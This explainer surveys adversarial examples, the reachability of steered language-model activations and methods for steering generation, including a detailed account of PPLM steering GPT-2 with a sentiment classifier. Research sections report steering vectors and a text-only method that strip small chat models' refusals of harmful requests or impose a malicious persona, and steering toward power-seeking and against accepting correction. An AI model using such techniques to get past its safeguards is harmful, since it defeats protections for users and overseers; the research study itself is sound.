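The gradient of a non-linear classifier changes from place to place, so its score can have a maximum. But that maximum need not be anywhere near the real examples. Suppose that positive reviews have a single coordinate with mean 2 and variance 1, and negative reviews have mean 0 and variance v. The exact log-odds are

−(h − 2)²/2 + h²/(2v) + constant.

For v greater than 1, the log-odds are highest at h = 2v/(v − 1). If v is 4, the maximum is at 2.67, close to the positive mean. If v is 1.1, the maximum is at 22, which is 20 standard deviations beyond the positive mean. The classifier is exact in both cases, but its score is highest where a review is most distinctively positive, which can be far from where positive reviews typically lie.

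A trained neural network offers no better guarantee. Many networks use units that output either zero or a linear function of their inputs, so the whole network is linear within each of many regions of its input space. An input that keeps moving in a straight line eventually enters a region it never leaves. From then on, the raw score rises forever, falls forever or stays constant, depending on how the network extrapolates beyond its training examples.

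In image experiments, gradient ascent easily finds inputs that score highly but look nothing like natural images. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, started from random noise and followed the gradient until a classifier gave a chosen class, such as "cat", a probability above 0.9. One of their networks classified ordinary test images with 94.8% accuracy, yet gradient ascent on its score still produced images that looked like noise.

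They did the same with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a description. Its score is the cosine between two vectors, so it cannot exceed 1. Natural images of a cat score about 0.3 against "an image of a cat", and noise scores about 0.25. Ascent reached 0.6 with images that look like noise to people, and it also reached 0.6 for a description made of random letters. An upper limit on the score therefore doesn't prevent this failure when natural examples score far below the limit.

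### Many inputs and few outputs

Researchers have long studied adversarial examples in image recognition, where a change too small for a person to notice makes a network assign the wrong class. One explanation is that the input has far more dimensions than the output. An image may have thousands of numbers and the network only ten classes, so there are many ways to change the image and few possible results.

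Similarly, in the worked example, a step of 4.04 spread over 4,096 coordinates changes each by about 0.06 standard deviations. The step is less than 5% of the typical distance between two negative reviews, but it is enough to turn a typical negative score into a typical positive one. The sampling error in the direction also grows with the number of dimensions. If the direction were estimated from the same 32 labels in only 100 dimensions, the score after covering the full distance would be 1.25 times the typical one instead of 11 times.

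Fort (2023) describes the idea geometrically in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*. The classes divide the input space into regions. When there are more dimensions than classes, the regions of all the classes can easily border one another, so almost any input has a neighbour in every other class. When there are many more classes than dimensions, most regions cannot touch.

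Language models make it possible to vary both sides of this comparison. A model with a vocabulary of V tokens has Vᵗ possible continuations of t tokens, so specifying one takes t log₂V bits. Suppose that an attacker can set the hidden states of a tokens, each with d coordinates stored in q bits. The attacker then controls a × d × q bits. If t is the length of the longest continuation that the attacker can reliably force, the number of input bits needed for each output bit is

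χ = adq / (t log₂V).

Fort (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations and Tokens*, measured χ by choosing random tokens for the prompt and the continuation. He used gradient steps to change the hidden states of the first few tokens just after the model had looked up their vectors. For each number of attacked tokens, he found the length at which the success rate fell to 50%. In the smallest Pythia model, changing one token's hidden state could force about 24 output tokens. With d = 512, q = 16 and V = 50,304, this gives

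χ = 512 × 16 / (24.2 × 15.6) ≈ 21.7.

Fort summarises the results as 16 to 25 bits of input control per bit of output. The five Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, ranged from 15 to 25. Three other models were higher, at 27, 29 and 49. The longest continuation that an attacker could force grew roughly in proportion to the number of attacked tokens, as the theory predicts. It varied less regularly with the width of the hidden state. The largest Pythia model's hidden state had 25% more coordinates than the next largest model's, but one attacked token controlled fewer output tokens.

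Fort also attacked the smallest model by replacing input tokens, trying every token in the vocabulary at each position in turn. Forcing one output token took about eight replacements, so χ was 8.3. Changing one hidden state is about 200 times as powerful as changing one token, but the two values of χ differ only by a factor of 2.6. Part of that difference may arise because the calculation counts 16 bits for every coordinate, when the model probably does not use them all. If the model used about six, the two values would match.

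These measurements concern which tokens a language model writes next and involve no separate classifier. An attacker who can change hidden states freely can make a linear sentiment classifier give any score by changing a single coordinate that has a non-zero weight. The results show how precisely a small part of the hidden states can control a model's output, but not how far a sentiment classifier's score can rise before the text becomes meaningless.

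Salvatore and colleagues make a version of the dimension argument that applies more directly to classifiers. They examine how many dimensions the set of all inputs that a classifier confidently assigns to a class has. For a linear classifier, this set is everything on one side of a boundary, so it has as many dimensions as the hidden state. Real hidden states vary in far fewer dimensions, as Ying and colleagues found in Llama 3.3 70B.

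To measure an effective number of dimensions, Salvatore and colleagues used the participation ratio

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the variances along the principal components. It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one component and the full number of dimensions if every component has equal variance. For small images with 3,072 numbers each, natural images of a class had a ratio of about 10, while images that ascent had found for a standard network had a ratio of about 3,060. In a simplified geometric model, a set with so many dimensions passes close to almost every point in the space, because few directions remain in which a point can be far from it.

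The researchers then compared 18 networks that differed in how well they resisted small attacks. The more resistant ones had confident sets with fewer dimensions, and ascent had to travel farther to reach them. Ascent from noise produced recognisable animals only for the most resistant networks, and only for a few classes. Even these networks had an average ratio of about 250.

This is good evidence that the size of the confident set is correlated with resistance to attack, but weaker evidence about which causes the other. The two measurements are also closely linked because every search began from random noise, which varies in all dimensions. If a confident set is close by, the images found there will keep most of that variation. Salvatore and colleagues expect language models to treat a similar excess of meaningless text confidently, but they tested only images.

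### Features that people do not see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) explain adversarial examples differently in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They define a feature as any function f of the input, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the average of y × f(x) is positive, and robust if that average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each x. A useful feature that is not robust still helps to classify ordinary images, but small changes to the images can reverse its correlation with the label. Because classifiers are trained only for accuracy, they use such features even if people cannot see them.

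To test this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered each training image so that a network would assign it to a randomly chosen class. They labelled the image with that class, so a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat", and trained a new network on these images. The labels looked random to a person. The new network was still 63.3% accurate on ordinary, correctly labelled images, where guessing among the ten classes would give 10%, so the tiny alterations must have contained real information about the classes.

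Goh (2019) found in *Robust Feature Leakage* that some of this information was of the ordinary, visible kind. In an experiment with random labels, faint traces of robust features could account for at least 23.5 of 88 percentage points of accuracy. But Ilyas and colleagues also ran a version in which every original class had a fixed wrong label. Visible features learned from that data point to the wrong answer on ordinary images, so leakage cannot explain why the new network still reached 43.7% accuracy on them.

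Another of their experiments suggests that the numbers of inputs and outputs don't explain everything. They altered the training images to keep mainly the features used by an attack-resistant network. Ordinary training on these images produced a more resistant network, although the numbers of inputs and classes stayed the same. Likewise, the 18 networks that Salvatore and colleagues compared all had the same numbers of inputs and classes, but some had no resistance to attack and others withstood it on about 70% of images. Salvatore and colleagues reply that what matters is the dimension of the confident set, which training can change. They also argue that the whole set is smaller in resistant networks, which they would not expect if training only made a network ignore certain features.

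The theory of Ilyas and colleagues predicts that a maximised hidden state will contain real evidence of the label in a form that people do not recognise. For example, a classifier trained on reviews that quote star ratings might favour hidden states that carry traces of a rating. Those traces would help it classify new reviews, whereas a pattern that arose purely from sampling error would not.

### Telling the explanations apart

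An adversarial example that uses a real feature should also fool other classifiers trained on similar data, since they have probably learned that feature too, while an example that exploits a quirk of one classifier should fool only that classifier. Nakkiran (2019) built examples of the second kind in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* by searching for changes that fooled one network while ten others still answered correctly. These images almost never fooled a newly trained network.

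In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this construction and also tested stability by randomly shifting, rotating or recolouring the altered images. The table combines their results with Nakkiran's for a standard set of small images.

| Test | Ordinary adversarial images | Images built to fool one network only |
|---|---|---|
| Fool a newly trained network (Nakkiran) | 52.1% | 0.8% |
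| Accuracy on ordinary images after training on them with random target labels (Crawford and colleagues) | 62.0% | 11.3% |
| Keep the false class after random shifts and recolouring (Crawford and colleagues) | 95.1% | 3.9% |

Both kinds therefore exist, and the search method and the size of the change affect which kind turns up. Crawford and colleagues found that 64% of ordinary adversarial images barely affected four other networks with the smallest permitted change, but only 0.2% did with a change eight times as large. Ilyas and colleagues claim only that useful, fragile features cause some adversarial examples, and accept that others have different causes.

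In the worked example, the estimated direction D combines a real difference with sampling error. Suppose someone trains a second classifier on 32 different labels, and its direction has a cosine of 0.16 with the first. After a step of 4.04 along the first direction, the first classifier gives the score of a typical positive review, but the second still gives a negative score. After a step of 24.7, the second gives a typical positive score, and the first gives a score 11 times as high. Disagreement between separately trained classifiers is therefore a useful sign of sampling error.

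Training a new classifier on the altered examples would be less informative here. Suppose someone pushes many hidden states forwards or backwards along D at random and labels each by the direction of its push. A new classifier trained on them would learn D and sort ordinary reviews as accurately as the first, even though most of D is sampling error. Success in this test shows that some of a direction is real information, but not that most of it is. If the pushes followed only the sampling error, the new classifier would do no better than chance, much as in Nakkiran's experiment.

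Neither test can distinguish sentiment from a cue that reliably accompanies it, such as a quoted star rating. Classifiers trained on different reviews would all learn to use the cue, so they would give similar scores to a hidden state that contained only the cue. Detecting this problem requires reviews in which the cue and the opinion conflict, or an independent judge.

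## Could any text produce the maximised hidden state?

Gradient ascent changes a hidden state directly, but a language model that reads text can produce only the hidden states that some sequence of tokens leads to. Almost certainly, no text leads to exactly the hidden state at which the ascent stops. That alone need not affect the model's output, because the same is true of a hidden state from real text after a harmless change in the ninth decimal place of one coordinate. The effect on the output depends on how far the changed hidden state lies from those of real text, and in which directions.

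### Why different prompts give different hidden states

In *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) ask whether any prompt can reproduce the hidden states of a steered model. They build on a result by Nikolaou and colleagues, who showed that language models are almost surely injective. This means that if a model's initial weights are random, then with probability 1, different prompts give different hidden states at their last tokens.

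The proof fixes two prompts and treats the model's weights, Θ, as the variables. Let r(Θ) and r′(Θ) be the hidden states at the last tokens of the two prompts, and let

f(Θ) = |r(Θ) − r′(Θ)|².

If the network uses smooth functions such as tanh or GELU, f is real-analytic, meaning it equals its Taylor series near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with no volume, just as x² − 1 is zero at only two points on a line. Finding one setting of the weights for which the two hidden states differ rules out the first case. Random initial weights then have probability zero of making the states equal, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that this remains true after a finite number of training steps.

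### Three theorems about steering

Steering in this setting adds the same vector v, times some strength, to the hidden state of every token at one layer. Mishra and colleagues apply the same method to

g(Θ) = |r̃(Θ) − r′(Θ)|²,

where r̃ is now a steered hidden state from one prompt and r′ is an unsteered hidden state from another. Their first theorem is that if v is random, the two are equal with probability zero.

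The second theorem gives the same result when v is the difference in means between two sets of example prompts. This v depends on the weights too, but it is a sum of hidden states, so g is still real-analytic. The proof again needs one setting of the weights for which g is not zero. Suppose the steered hidden state is at position i and the unsteered one at a different position, k. Mishra and colleagues set all the weights to zero except the vectors Pᵢ and Pₖ that mark these positions, so that a hidden state depends only on its position. The steering vector becomes v = ζᵢPᵢ + ζₖPₖ, where ζₖ is the share of positive examples with length k minus the share of negative examples with that length, and ζᵢ is the same for length i. The gap between the two hidden states is

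(1 − ζₖ)Pₖ − (1 + ζᵢ)Pᵢ.

This is zero only if every positive example has length k and every negative one has length i. The proof excludes that case by assuming that the examples vary in length.

For prompts that meet at the same position, the proof also assumes that no position has the same token in every example of a set. Mishra and colleagues believe that all practical datasets satisfy this condition, but the sentiment template of Tigges and colleagues does not, because every example begins with "I thought this movie was". The proof as written does not cover such a dataset, although its conclusion very probably still holds.

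The third theorem covers a steering vector v chosen to produce a match. Anyone who knows the hidden states of two prompts can subtract the first from the second to get a v that turns the first exactly into the second. But steering adds the same v at the next token too, where the steered and unsteered hidden states almost surely differ. The theorem does not cover changing only one token's hidden state or using a different vector for each token.

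### Searching for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues also searched for matching prompts on three small chat models: Llama-3.2-1B, Qwen-2.5-0.5B and Gemma-3-1B. They tested two steering vectors, each on ten prompts. One stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and the other gave them a malicious persona.

The first search used SipIt, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from its hidden states. It tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one produces the given hidden state, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position. SipIt recovered the prompts from unsteered hidden states in all three models, with distances of practically zero. It failed at the first token when given steered hidden states, for every model and prompt, because even the closest token's hidden state was far from the steered one.

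Failure at the first token is weak evidence. No text comes before that token, so its hidden state can take only as many values as there are tokens in the vocabulary, about 128,000 for Llama. In a 2,048-dimensional space, almost any change to a hidden state would produce one that matches none of these values. The nearest tokens are more informative. When the researchers took the nearest token at each position, they usually recovered the original prompt, even with strong steering, and the model continued from it as it would without steering. Steering had therefore moved the hidden states away from their starting points without bringing them close to the hidden state of any other token.

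SipIt assumes that the matching prompt is as long as the original. To relax this assumption, the researchers placed between 1 and 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before the test request, which is known to weaken refusals. They measured the straight-line distance between the steered and unsteered hidden states at the same tokens. In Llama, the distance was smallest with no examples and grew as they added more, even though 32 or 64 examples could get the model to comply. In the other two models, the distance barely changed or rose slightly.

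This result is hard to interpret because straight-line distance counts every direction equally. Adding 64 examples changes much of what a hidden state records about the preceding text, so the distance could grow even if the examples also moved the hidden state along the steering vector. Measuring movement along that vector separately would show whether they did.

A model can also behave the same way from different hidden states, so showing that text can produce a behaviour doesn't show that it can produce a particular hidden state. On 572 harmful requests, a simple text-only method raised Llama-3.2-1B's compliance rate from 16% to 96%, compared with 98% for steering. But on a Llama 3 8B model with extra training against changes to its hidden states, the text method never worked, while steering worked 91% of the time. These rates come from searching the answers for standard refusal phrases.

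### What "unreachable" leaves open

None of the theorems covers the weight vector of a logistic regression, but a shorter argument works for any direction. A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens from a finite vocabulary, so all possible prompts could be put in a numbered list, and the hidden states that a given model can reach are countable. Each step length a gives a different point h + aw on the line from a hidden state h in the direction w, so at most countably many step lengths end on a reachable hidden state. If the step length is drawn at random from a continuous range, the step therefore ends on an unreachable point with probability 1.

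This argument applies equally to a step of a billionth of a standard deviation and a step of 40 standard deviations. The later layers compute a continuous function of the hidden state, so the tiny step hardly changes the model's predictions, while the large one may ruin them. The theorems put both hidden states in the same category and don't show how far either is from real text. Mishra and colleagues leave that question to future work.

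The proofs also assume exact real numbers, whereas computers round. If each of the 2,048 coordinates in Llama-3.2-1B has 16 bits, a hidden state has 32,768 bits. Each token carries about 17 bits, so there are more prompts of 1,940 tokens than possible hidden states, and some of these prompts must share one. "Probability zero" is therefore not literally true on a computer, though this does not show that any particular steered hidden state is reachable. Mishra and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not cover rounding, but they found similar results when they repeated the experiments on a version of Llama with 4-bit numbers.

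### How to measure the departure from real text

The most direct measure is the distance to natural hidden states, but how large it seems depends on the units. In the earlier worked example with 32 labels, positive reviews are typically 64 standard deviations from their centre, because small deviations in 4,096 coordinates add up. Moving a typical negative review by the full step of 24.7 puts it about 67.9 from the positive centre. That is only 6% farther than usual, but these distances have a standard deviation of just 0.7 in the same units, so the changed hidden state is more than five standard deviations beyond the typical distance.

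Real hidden states do not form a sphere, so measuring their distances properly requires a model of where they lie. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on a billion hidden states that Llama models computed from web text. During training, a network receives a mixture of a hidden state z and random noise ε, given by (1 − t)z + tε, and learns to predict ε − z, the direction from the hidden state to the noise. Starting from pure noise and following these predictions backwards in small steps produces artificial hidden states.

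To test how natural these are, Luo and colleagues used the Fréchet distance, which compares the means and covariances of two sets:

|μ₁ − μ₂|² + tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½).

For Llama 8B, the distance between artificial and real hidden states was 5.93, compared with 2.60 between two samples of real ones. This measure is less suitable for steering. Adding the same vector v to every hidden state shifts the mean by v and leaves the covariance unchanged, so the distance is |v|² whether real hidden states vary widely in that direction or hardly at all.

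In another test, Luo and colleagues mixed real hidden states with an equal share of noise, used the diffusion model to remove the noise, and put the results back into Llama 8B. Its average loss per token rose by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each hidden state from a small number of features. Luo and colleagues suggest that a high error in the diffusion model's predictions could flag unusual hidden states, but they did not test this on steered ones.

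Another check is to look at what the later layers do with the changed hidden state. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) steered a model between predictions for number distributions with means from 300 to 700. Moving the hidden state in a straight line pushed the predictions far outside the family of distributions with the intended spread, while moving it along a curve fitted to natural hidden states kept them closer to that family.

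The last measure is the coherence of the text that the steered model generates. Perplexity under the unsteered model takes little compute to calculate, but a text that repeats one phrase can score well. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) cites several studies that found perplexity unreliable as a measure of quality. It also found that simple text statistics could replace ratings by a language model, which take more compute. Coherent text shows that the model can still write normally from a hidden state, even if no prompt would produce that state.

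### Pulling a hidden state back

The simplest safeguards limit the size of the change. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) rescales each steered hidden state to its original length and keeps its component along v within a fixed range. Rescaling doesn't undo the change in direction. If v is as long as the original state h and at right angles to it, adding v and rescaling gives a state that points 45 degrees away from h, and everything h contained shrinks by 29%.

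Luo and colleagues instead use their diffusion model to correct a steered hidden state. They mix it with an equal share of noise, then remove the noise in 20 steps. This removes unnatural details and, ideally, keeps the intended change. More noise allows a stronger correction but loses more of the original content. The corrected hidden state is still almost surely unreachable, because the diffusion model's output can vary continuously. The model also processes each token separately, so it cannot detect whether the hidden states of neighbouring tokens fit together.

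They tested this on sentiment by adding the difference in means to Llama 1B's hidden states while the model completed a given opening. A language model rated the results for positive sentiment and fluency. Larger diffusion models with more training gave better results. The correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as a typical hidden state, since shorter vectors left less to correct. The correction does not make extreme steering fluent. In their examples with a malicious persona, the researchers compared corrected and uncorrected steering at strengths where both scored 34 out of 100 for fluency.

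### Curved paths

If natural hidden states lie near a curved surface, a straight step between two points on the surface leaves it, just as the straight-line midpoint between two places on the Earth's surface is underground. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore steer along curves. They use kernel principal component analysis to map hidden states into a space whose coordinates include products of two or three of the original coordinates. In this space they keep the main components and move in a straight line from one class mean towards the other. They then use an approximate inverse to convert the result into an ordinary hidden state, so the straight line corresponds to a curved path among ordinary hidden states. Finally, they add back the part of the original hidden state that the main components left out.

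On two small models, Raval and colleagues compared this with a straight step along the difference in means. The first four rows of the table give the increase, in percentage points, in the probability of choosing an answer that matches the behaviour. The remaining rows give the increase in a language model's rating, out of 100, of a trait in free text.

| Behaviour or trait | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, curved |
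|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting correction | 2.1 | 93.4 | 21 | 17 |
| Power-seeking | 2.9 | 14.9 | 16 | 47 |
| Self-awareness | 0.6 | 25.4 | 14 | 24 |
| Wealth-seeking | 2.3 | 6.7 | 15 | 28 |
| Excitement | 90 | 90 | 41.4 | 37.9 |
| Humour | 85 | 75 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Rudeness | 61 | 100 | 85.7 | 26.1 |
| Sadness | 85 | 100 | 15.4 | 19.5 |

The curved path did better than straight steps in seven of the eight multiple-choice comparisons, though on Phi the straight steps hardly worked. In free text it was better in three comparisons, worse in four and equal in one. The researchers also scored the traits with classifiers trained on hidden states, and these scores agreed with the language model's ratings. This agreement is weak confirmation, because a steering step can raise such a classifier's score directly.

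Raval and colleagues report no coherence scores for these results, so the stronger effects may have made the text less coherent. They measured the distance from natural states only on artificial data, where points lay on patches of a sphere. When the patches were strongly curved, the curved path strayed about a third as far from the surface as the straight path did. The two paths performed similarly when there was little curvature.

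Their evidence that real hidden states are curved is also open to doubt. They trained networks to compress hidden states into a few coordinates, then divided the shortest distance along the learned surface by the straight-line distance between the compressed points. As they define the ratio, the two distances are measured in different spaces, so a flat surface would have a ratio of 2 if its decoder doubled every length.

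### A learned flow

Other methods learn the path from examples of the desired text. Jin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Steering Vector*, train a network to give a velocity u(h, t, c), which depends on the current hidden state h, the time t and a written description c of the concept. The hidden state moves in N small steps,

hₖ₊₁ = hₖ + (T/N) u(hₖ, kT/N, c),

where the total time T controls the strength. Since the velocity changes along the way, the path can bend, and different tokens can move in different directions. Training rewards the network for making the language model more likely to write texts that show the concept. It includes no term for staying close to natural hidden states, and Jin and colleagues do not measure that distance.

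They evaluated the method on AxBench, with GPT-4o mini as the judge and combined scores from 0 to 2. On Gemma-2-2B, with concepts from the training set, the flow scored 1.025 and the difference in means scored 0.178. On new concepts, a single-step flow, which follows a straight line, scored 0.837, while two steps scored 0.970, three 1.015 and ten 1.020. Most of the advantage over the difference in means therefore seems to come from the 98 million trained weights and from fitting each step to its token and context, rather than from the shape of the path.

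A simple prompt asking for the concept scored 0.762 on the same new concepts. On the larger Gemma-2-9B, prompting scored 1.091 and the flow 1.113, a negligible difference. Strong steering still damaged the text. When Jin and colleagues doubled the total time from 2 to 4 on the smaller model, the concept rating reached 1.33 out of 2, but fluency was only 0.85.

### Steps scaled to the gap between classes

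A step in a straight line can also stay closer to natural hidden states if its length is based on the gap between the classes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* compares three such methods on Llama-3.3-70B, all of which use the direction found by logistic regression. The first, fixed method measures the gap between the class means along that direction and adds a multiple of it to every token's hidden state. The other two change only the hidden states on the wrong side of the classifier's threshold. The second method moves them to a target beyond the mean of the desired class. The third reflects them across the threshold, so those farther from it move more.

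The researchers instructed the model to be dishonest or dismissive, then tried to undo the effect by steering. The table gives another language model's ratings out of 100, with coherence in brackets, at each method's best settings.

| Steering | Honesty (coherence) | Compassion (coherence) |
|---|---|---|
| None, with good instructions | 93 (95) | 81 (94) |
| None, with bad instructions | 24 (94) | 25 (88) |
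| Fixed step for every token | 75 (89) | 78 (87) |
| Selected tokens, moved to a target | 77 (87) | 75 (91) |
| Selected tokens, reflected | 62 (89) | 71 (95) |

Steering only selected tokens improved coherence by four to eight points for compassion, though it had a weaker effect on compassion itself. It did not improve coherence for honesty. The coherence scores had little room to differ because the researchers considered only settings that kept at least 90% of the coherence the unsteered model had when given good instructions.

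These settings were also unnaturally large. The best fixed steps were four times the gap between the classes for honesty and twice the gap for compassion. The best targets were 36 standard deviations beyond the mean of the desired class for honesty and 24 for compassion. The standard-deviation figures overstate the departure because they are based on averages over whole responses, which vary less than the single tokens that the method moves. If a response had 100 independent tokens, 36 standard deviations of the average would equal 3.6 for a single token. Real tokens are not independent, so the true figure for honesty is probably between 3.6 and 36.

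The advantage of leaving some tokens unchanged was clearer in other tests. The fixed step lowered scores on all three tests of general ability, while reflection preserved them best. The target method preserved scores when applied to compassion but lowered them somewhat when applied to honesty, because many neutral tokens fell on the dishonest side of the threshold and were corrected unnecessarily. In conversations of five to ten turns, the fixed step caused the most repetition and reflection caused the least.

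## What happened when a sentiment classifier steered GPT-2?

In 2019, Dathathri and colleagues steered GPT-2 with a sentiment classifier trained on film reviews. Their method, the Plug and Play Language Model, changes the model's internal state while the model generates text. People rated the steered text much less fluent, although its perplexity, a standard automatic measure of fluency, was no worse.

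### How the steering works

The study used a version of GPT-2 with 345 million parameters. The classifier was a single linear layer with about a thousand weights per class, and its input was the mean of the final-layer hidden states. Dathathri and colleagues trained it on SST-5, a version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank with five classes from very negative to very positive, and steered GPT-2 towards the two extremes.

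The method changes the keys and values stored in GPT-2's attention layers, rather than the hidden states that the classifier reads. Each attention layer stores a key vector and a value vector for every token it processes. The model compares each later token with the stored keys to set the weight of each earlier token, then adds up the stored values using those weights. Changing the keys and values therefore alters how the existing text influences the next word without changing the text itself.

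For each new token, the procedure runs as follows:

1. The model computes the probabilities of all possible next tokens from the stored keys and values.
2. The classifier needs a hidden state for the next token, which the model has not chosen yet. The program therefore feeds the model an average of the vectors for all the tokens, weighted by their probabilities, and includes the resulting hidden state in the mean.
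3. The program computes the gradient of ln p, where p is the classifier's probability for the requested sentiment, and moves the keys and values a small step along it.
4. After 3 to 10 such steps (10 for sentiment), the model recomputes the probabilities and samples the next token.

The average in the second step generally doesn't match the vector of any real token, so the classifier scores an input that no text would produce. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that this gives a biased estimate, but they preferred averaging to two alternatives that they expected to converge more slowly.

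If ΔH is the change to the keys and values and g is the gradient, each step is

ΔH ← ΔH + α g / |g|^γ.

For sentiment, the step size α was 0.03 and γ was 1, so every step within a layer had the same length. The changes accumulated because the program adjusted the entries for all earlier tokens each time the model generated a new one.

### What held the text together

To keep the text probable, the method adds a penalty of 0.01 times the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities with and without the change. At that weight, the penalty does little to limit the change until the classifier is almost certain. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.99 adds 0.68 to ln p, enough to offset the penalty on a divergence of up to 68. Making the model certain to write a word it would otherwise write one time in a thousand gives a divergence, relative to the original model, of only 6.9. Raising p from 0.99 to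 0.999 adds just 0.009, which offsets the penalty on a divergence of up to 0.9.

The method also samples each token from a mixture of the modified distribution p̃ and the original distribution p:

q(x) ∝ p̃(x)^0.95 × p(x)^0.05.

This is a weak constraint too. If the original model gives a word a millionth of the probability that the modified model gives it, the mixture only halves the word's weight, because (10⁻⁶)^0.05 is about 0.5. In all the experiments, the model then chose from the ten most probable tokens, which excluded the least likely words.

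When the study ranked several texts by the classifier's score, it first removed repetitive ones. It calculated the share of distinct words, word pairs and word triples in each text and discarded any text where the three shares averaged below 0.9.

Dathathri and colleagues warn that unchecked steering leads to "unrealistic adversarial or fooling examples", but they cite earlier research for this and do not measure it themselves. They never switch off the KL penalty or the mixing for the sentiment classifier, so their results do not show how much either one helped.

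The appendices show text breaking down when the steps are too large, but these examples use a list of science words instead of a classifier. The score was the logarithm of the probability that the next token would be on the list. GPT-2 continued "The potato" with grammatical but increasingly strange sentences at step sizes up to 0.04. At 0.05 it began to repeat "experiment" in the second sentence, and at 0.1 it did so after seven words. "Experiment" is on the list, so this text came close to the highest possible score. In other examples, similar repetition appeared at a step size of 0.03, and stopping the updates after 20 tokens prevented it. All these examples used the KL penalty and the mixing.

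### What people judged

The sentiment test used 15 openings, such as "The lake" and "The last time". Each version of the method produced 90 texts, three per opening for each sentiment. Annotators saw pairs of texts from different versions and chose the one that better showed the requested sentiment, or answered "both" or "neither". Three people judged each pair, and the majority answer counted. Annotators also rated fluency from 1 to 5.

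| Version | Negative, human | Positive, human | Both, human | Both, external classifier | Perplexity | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, one sample | 34.8% | 3.7% | 19.3% | 52.2% | 42.1 | 3.54 |
| GPT-2, best of ten | 54.8% | 28.1% | 41.5% | 62.2% | 44.6 | 3.65 |
| Steered, one sample | 37.8% | 41.5% | 39.6% | 64.4% | 41.8 | 2.79 |
| Steered, best of ten | 72.6% | 74.8% | 73.7% | 78.8% | 46.6 | 3.29 |

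Nearly all the benefit of steering a single sample came from the positive texts. Out of 135 comparisons per sentiment for each version, successes rose from 5 to 56 for positive texts but only from 47 to 51 for negative ones. Fluency fell for both, from 3.41 to 2.74 for positive texts and from 3.67 to 2.84 for negative ones.

A third classifier, trained to recognise clickbait, gave a similar result. Steering one sample lowered the success rate from 36.3% to 33.3% and fluency from 3.46 to 2.85. Gradient steps alone clearly worked for only one of the three targets.

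Steering helped more when combined with ranking. The best of ten steered texts were on target more often than the best of ten ordinary ones, by 12 percentage points for clickbait, 18 for negative sentiment and 47 for positive sentiment. The difference was greatest where GPT-2 rarely produced the target without steering. If each ordinary text has a 3.7% chance of being positive, ten independent texts include at least one positive text only 31% of the time. Ranking ordinary texts reached 28.1%, so the classifier usually picked a positive text when there was one, and a better classifier could hardly have improved on that. The 31% figure is a rough estimate, because some openings lead to positive text more often than others.

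The ranked versions also recovered two thirds of the fluency lost to steering. This may be due to the repetition filter rather than the ranking, since the ranked versions used both and the study has no version with only one of the two.

Steering with word lists reduced fluency much less, from 3.60 to 3.39 without ranking, even though it changed the topic of many texts. For these lists, the program took three steps per token with a step size of 0.01 and changed only the entries for the last five tokens. The steps for the sentiment classifier were larger and more numerous, which may explain the difference, although the two settings also scaled the gradient differently.

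### Comparisons with other methods

The success rates depend partly on what annotators saw alongside each text, so small differences between tests mean little. The best of ten steered texts scored 73.7% against the other versions in the table, but 61.1% in a separate comparison with a method called weighted decoding.

Weighted decoding multiplies each candidate token's probability by the classifier's probability that the text with that token added has the requested sentiment. It does not change the model's internal state. It achieved the requested sentiment in 18.9% of cases, about the same as ordinary GPT-2, with a fluency score of 3.67. The effect was probably weak because the classifier averages over the whole text. In a text of 50 tokens, adding one more moves the mean by only about a fiftieth of the difference between the new token and the mean, so most candidates get nearly the same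 weight.

Dathathri and colleagues also compared their method with CTRL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model trained to follow labels such as a review's star rating. CTRL succeeded in 76.7% of cases and the best steered texts in 70.0%, a difference of two texts out of 30. CTRL's text was somewhat more fluent, scoring 3.54 against 3.36.

### What perplexity and the external classifier measured

The version with the lowest perplexity in the table has the worst human rating for fluency. Steering one sample lowered fluency by 0.75 points, more than four times the standard error if the 90 texts are independent. Perplexity fell by 0.3, but it varied widely between texts. The standard error of this difference is about 5, so a moderate change would have been impossible to detect.

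Repetition may also have kept perplexity low. The study calculated perplexity with GPT, the predecessor of GPT-2. One positive text about chicken calls it "wonderfully moist, perfectly delicious, superbly fresh", and after two such phrases GPT can easily predict a third.

The external sentiment classifier, trained on IMDB reviews, gave much higher success rates than people did. This could be because IMDB labels are either positive or negative, so the classifier had to choose one, whereas people could answer "neither". The gap therefore does not show that the steered text fooled the classifier. If half the neutral texts count as correct by chance, turning a neutral text into a positive one adds a full success to the human count and, on average, half a success to the classifier's. The gains fit this explanation fairly well. The human figure rose by 54 points from ordinary GPT-2 to the best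 of ten steered texts, and the classifier's rose by 27.

The two measures disagreed far more about a GPT-2 model trained on human preferences to write positive text. It succeeded in 78% of cases according to the classifier but only 13% according to the annotators.

### Did film reviews teach it about chickens?

The openings included "The chicken", "The road" and "The president of the country", and only "The movie" was explicitly about film. Dathathri and colleagues conclude that a classifier trained on one subject can provide useful gradients for text on others. The positive results support this conclusion, because "The movie" accounted for only 9 of the 135 comparisons and so at least 47 of the 56 successes came from other openings. The negative results add almost no support.

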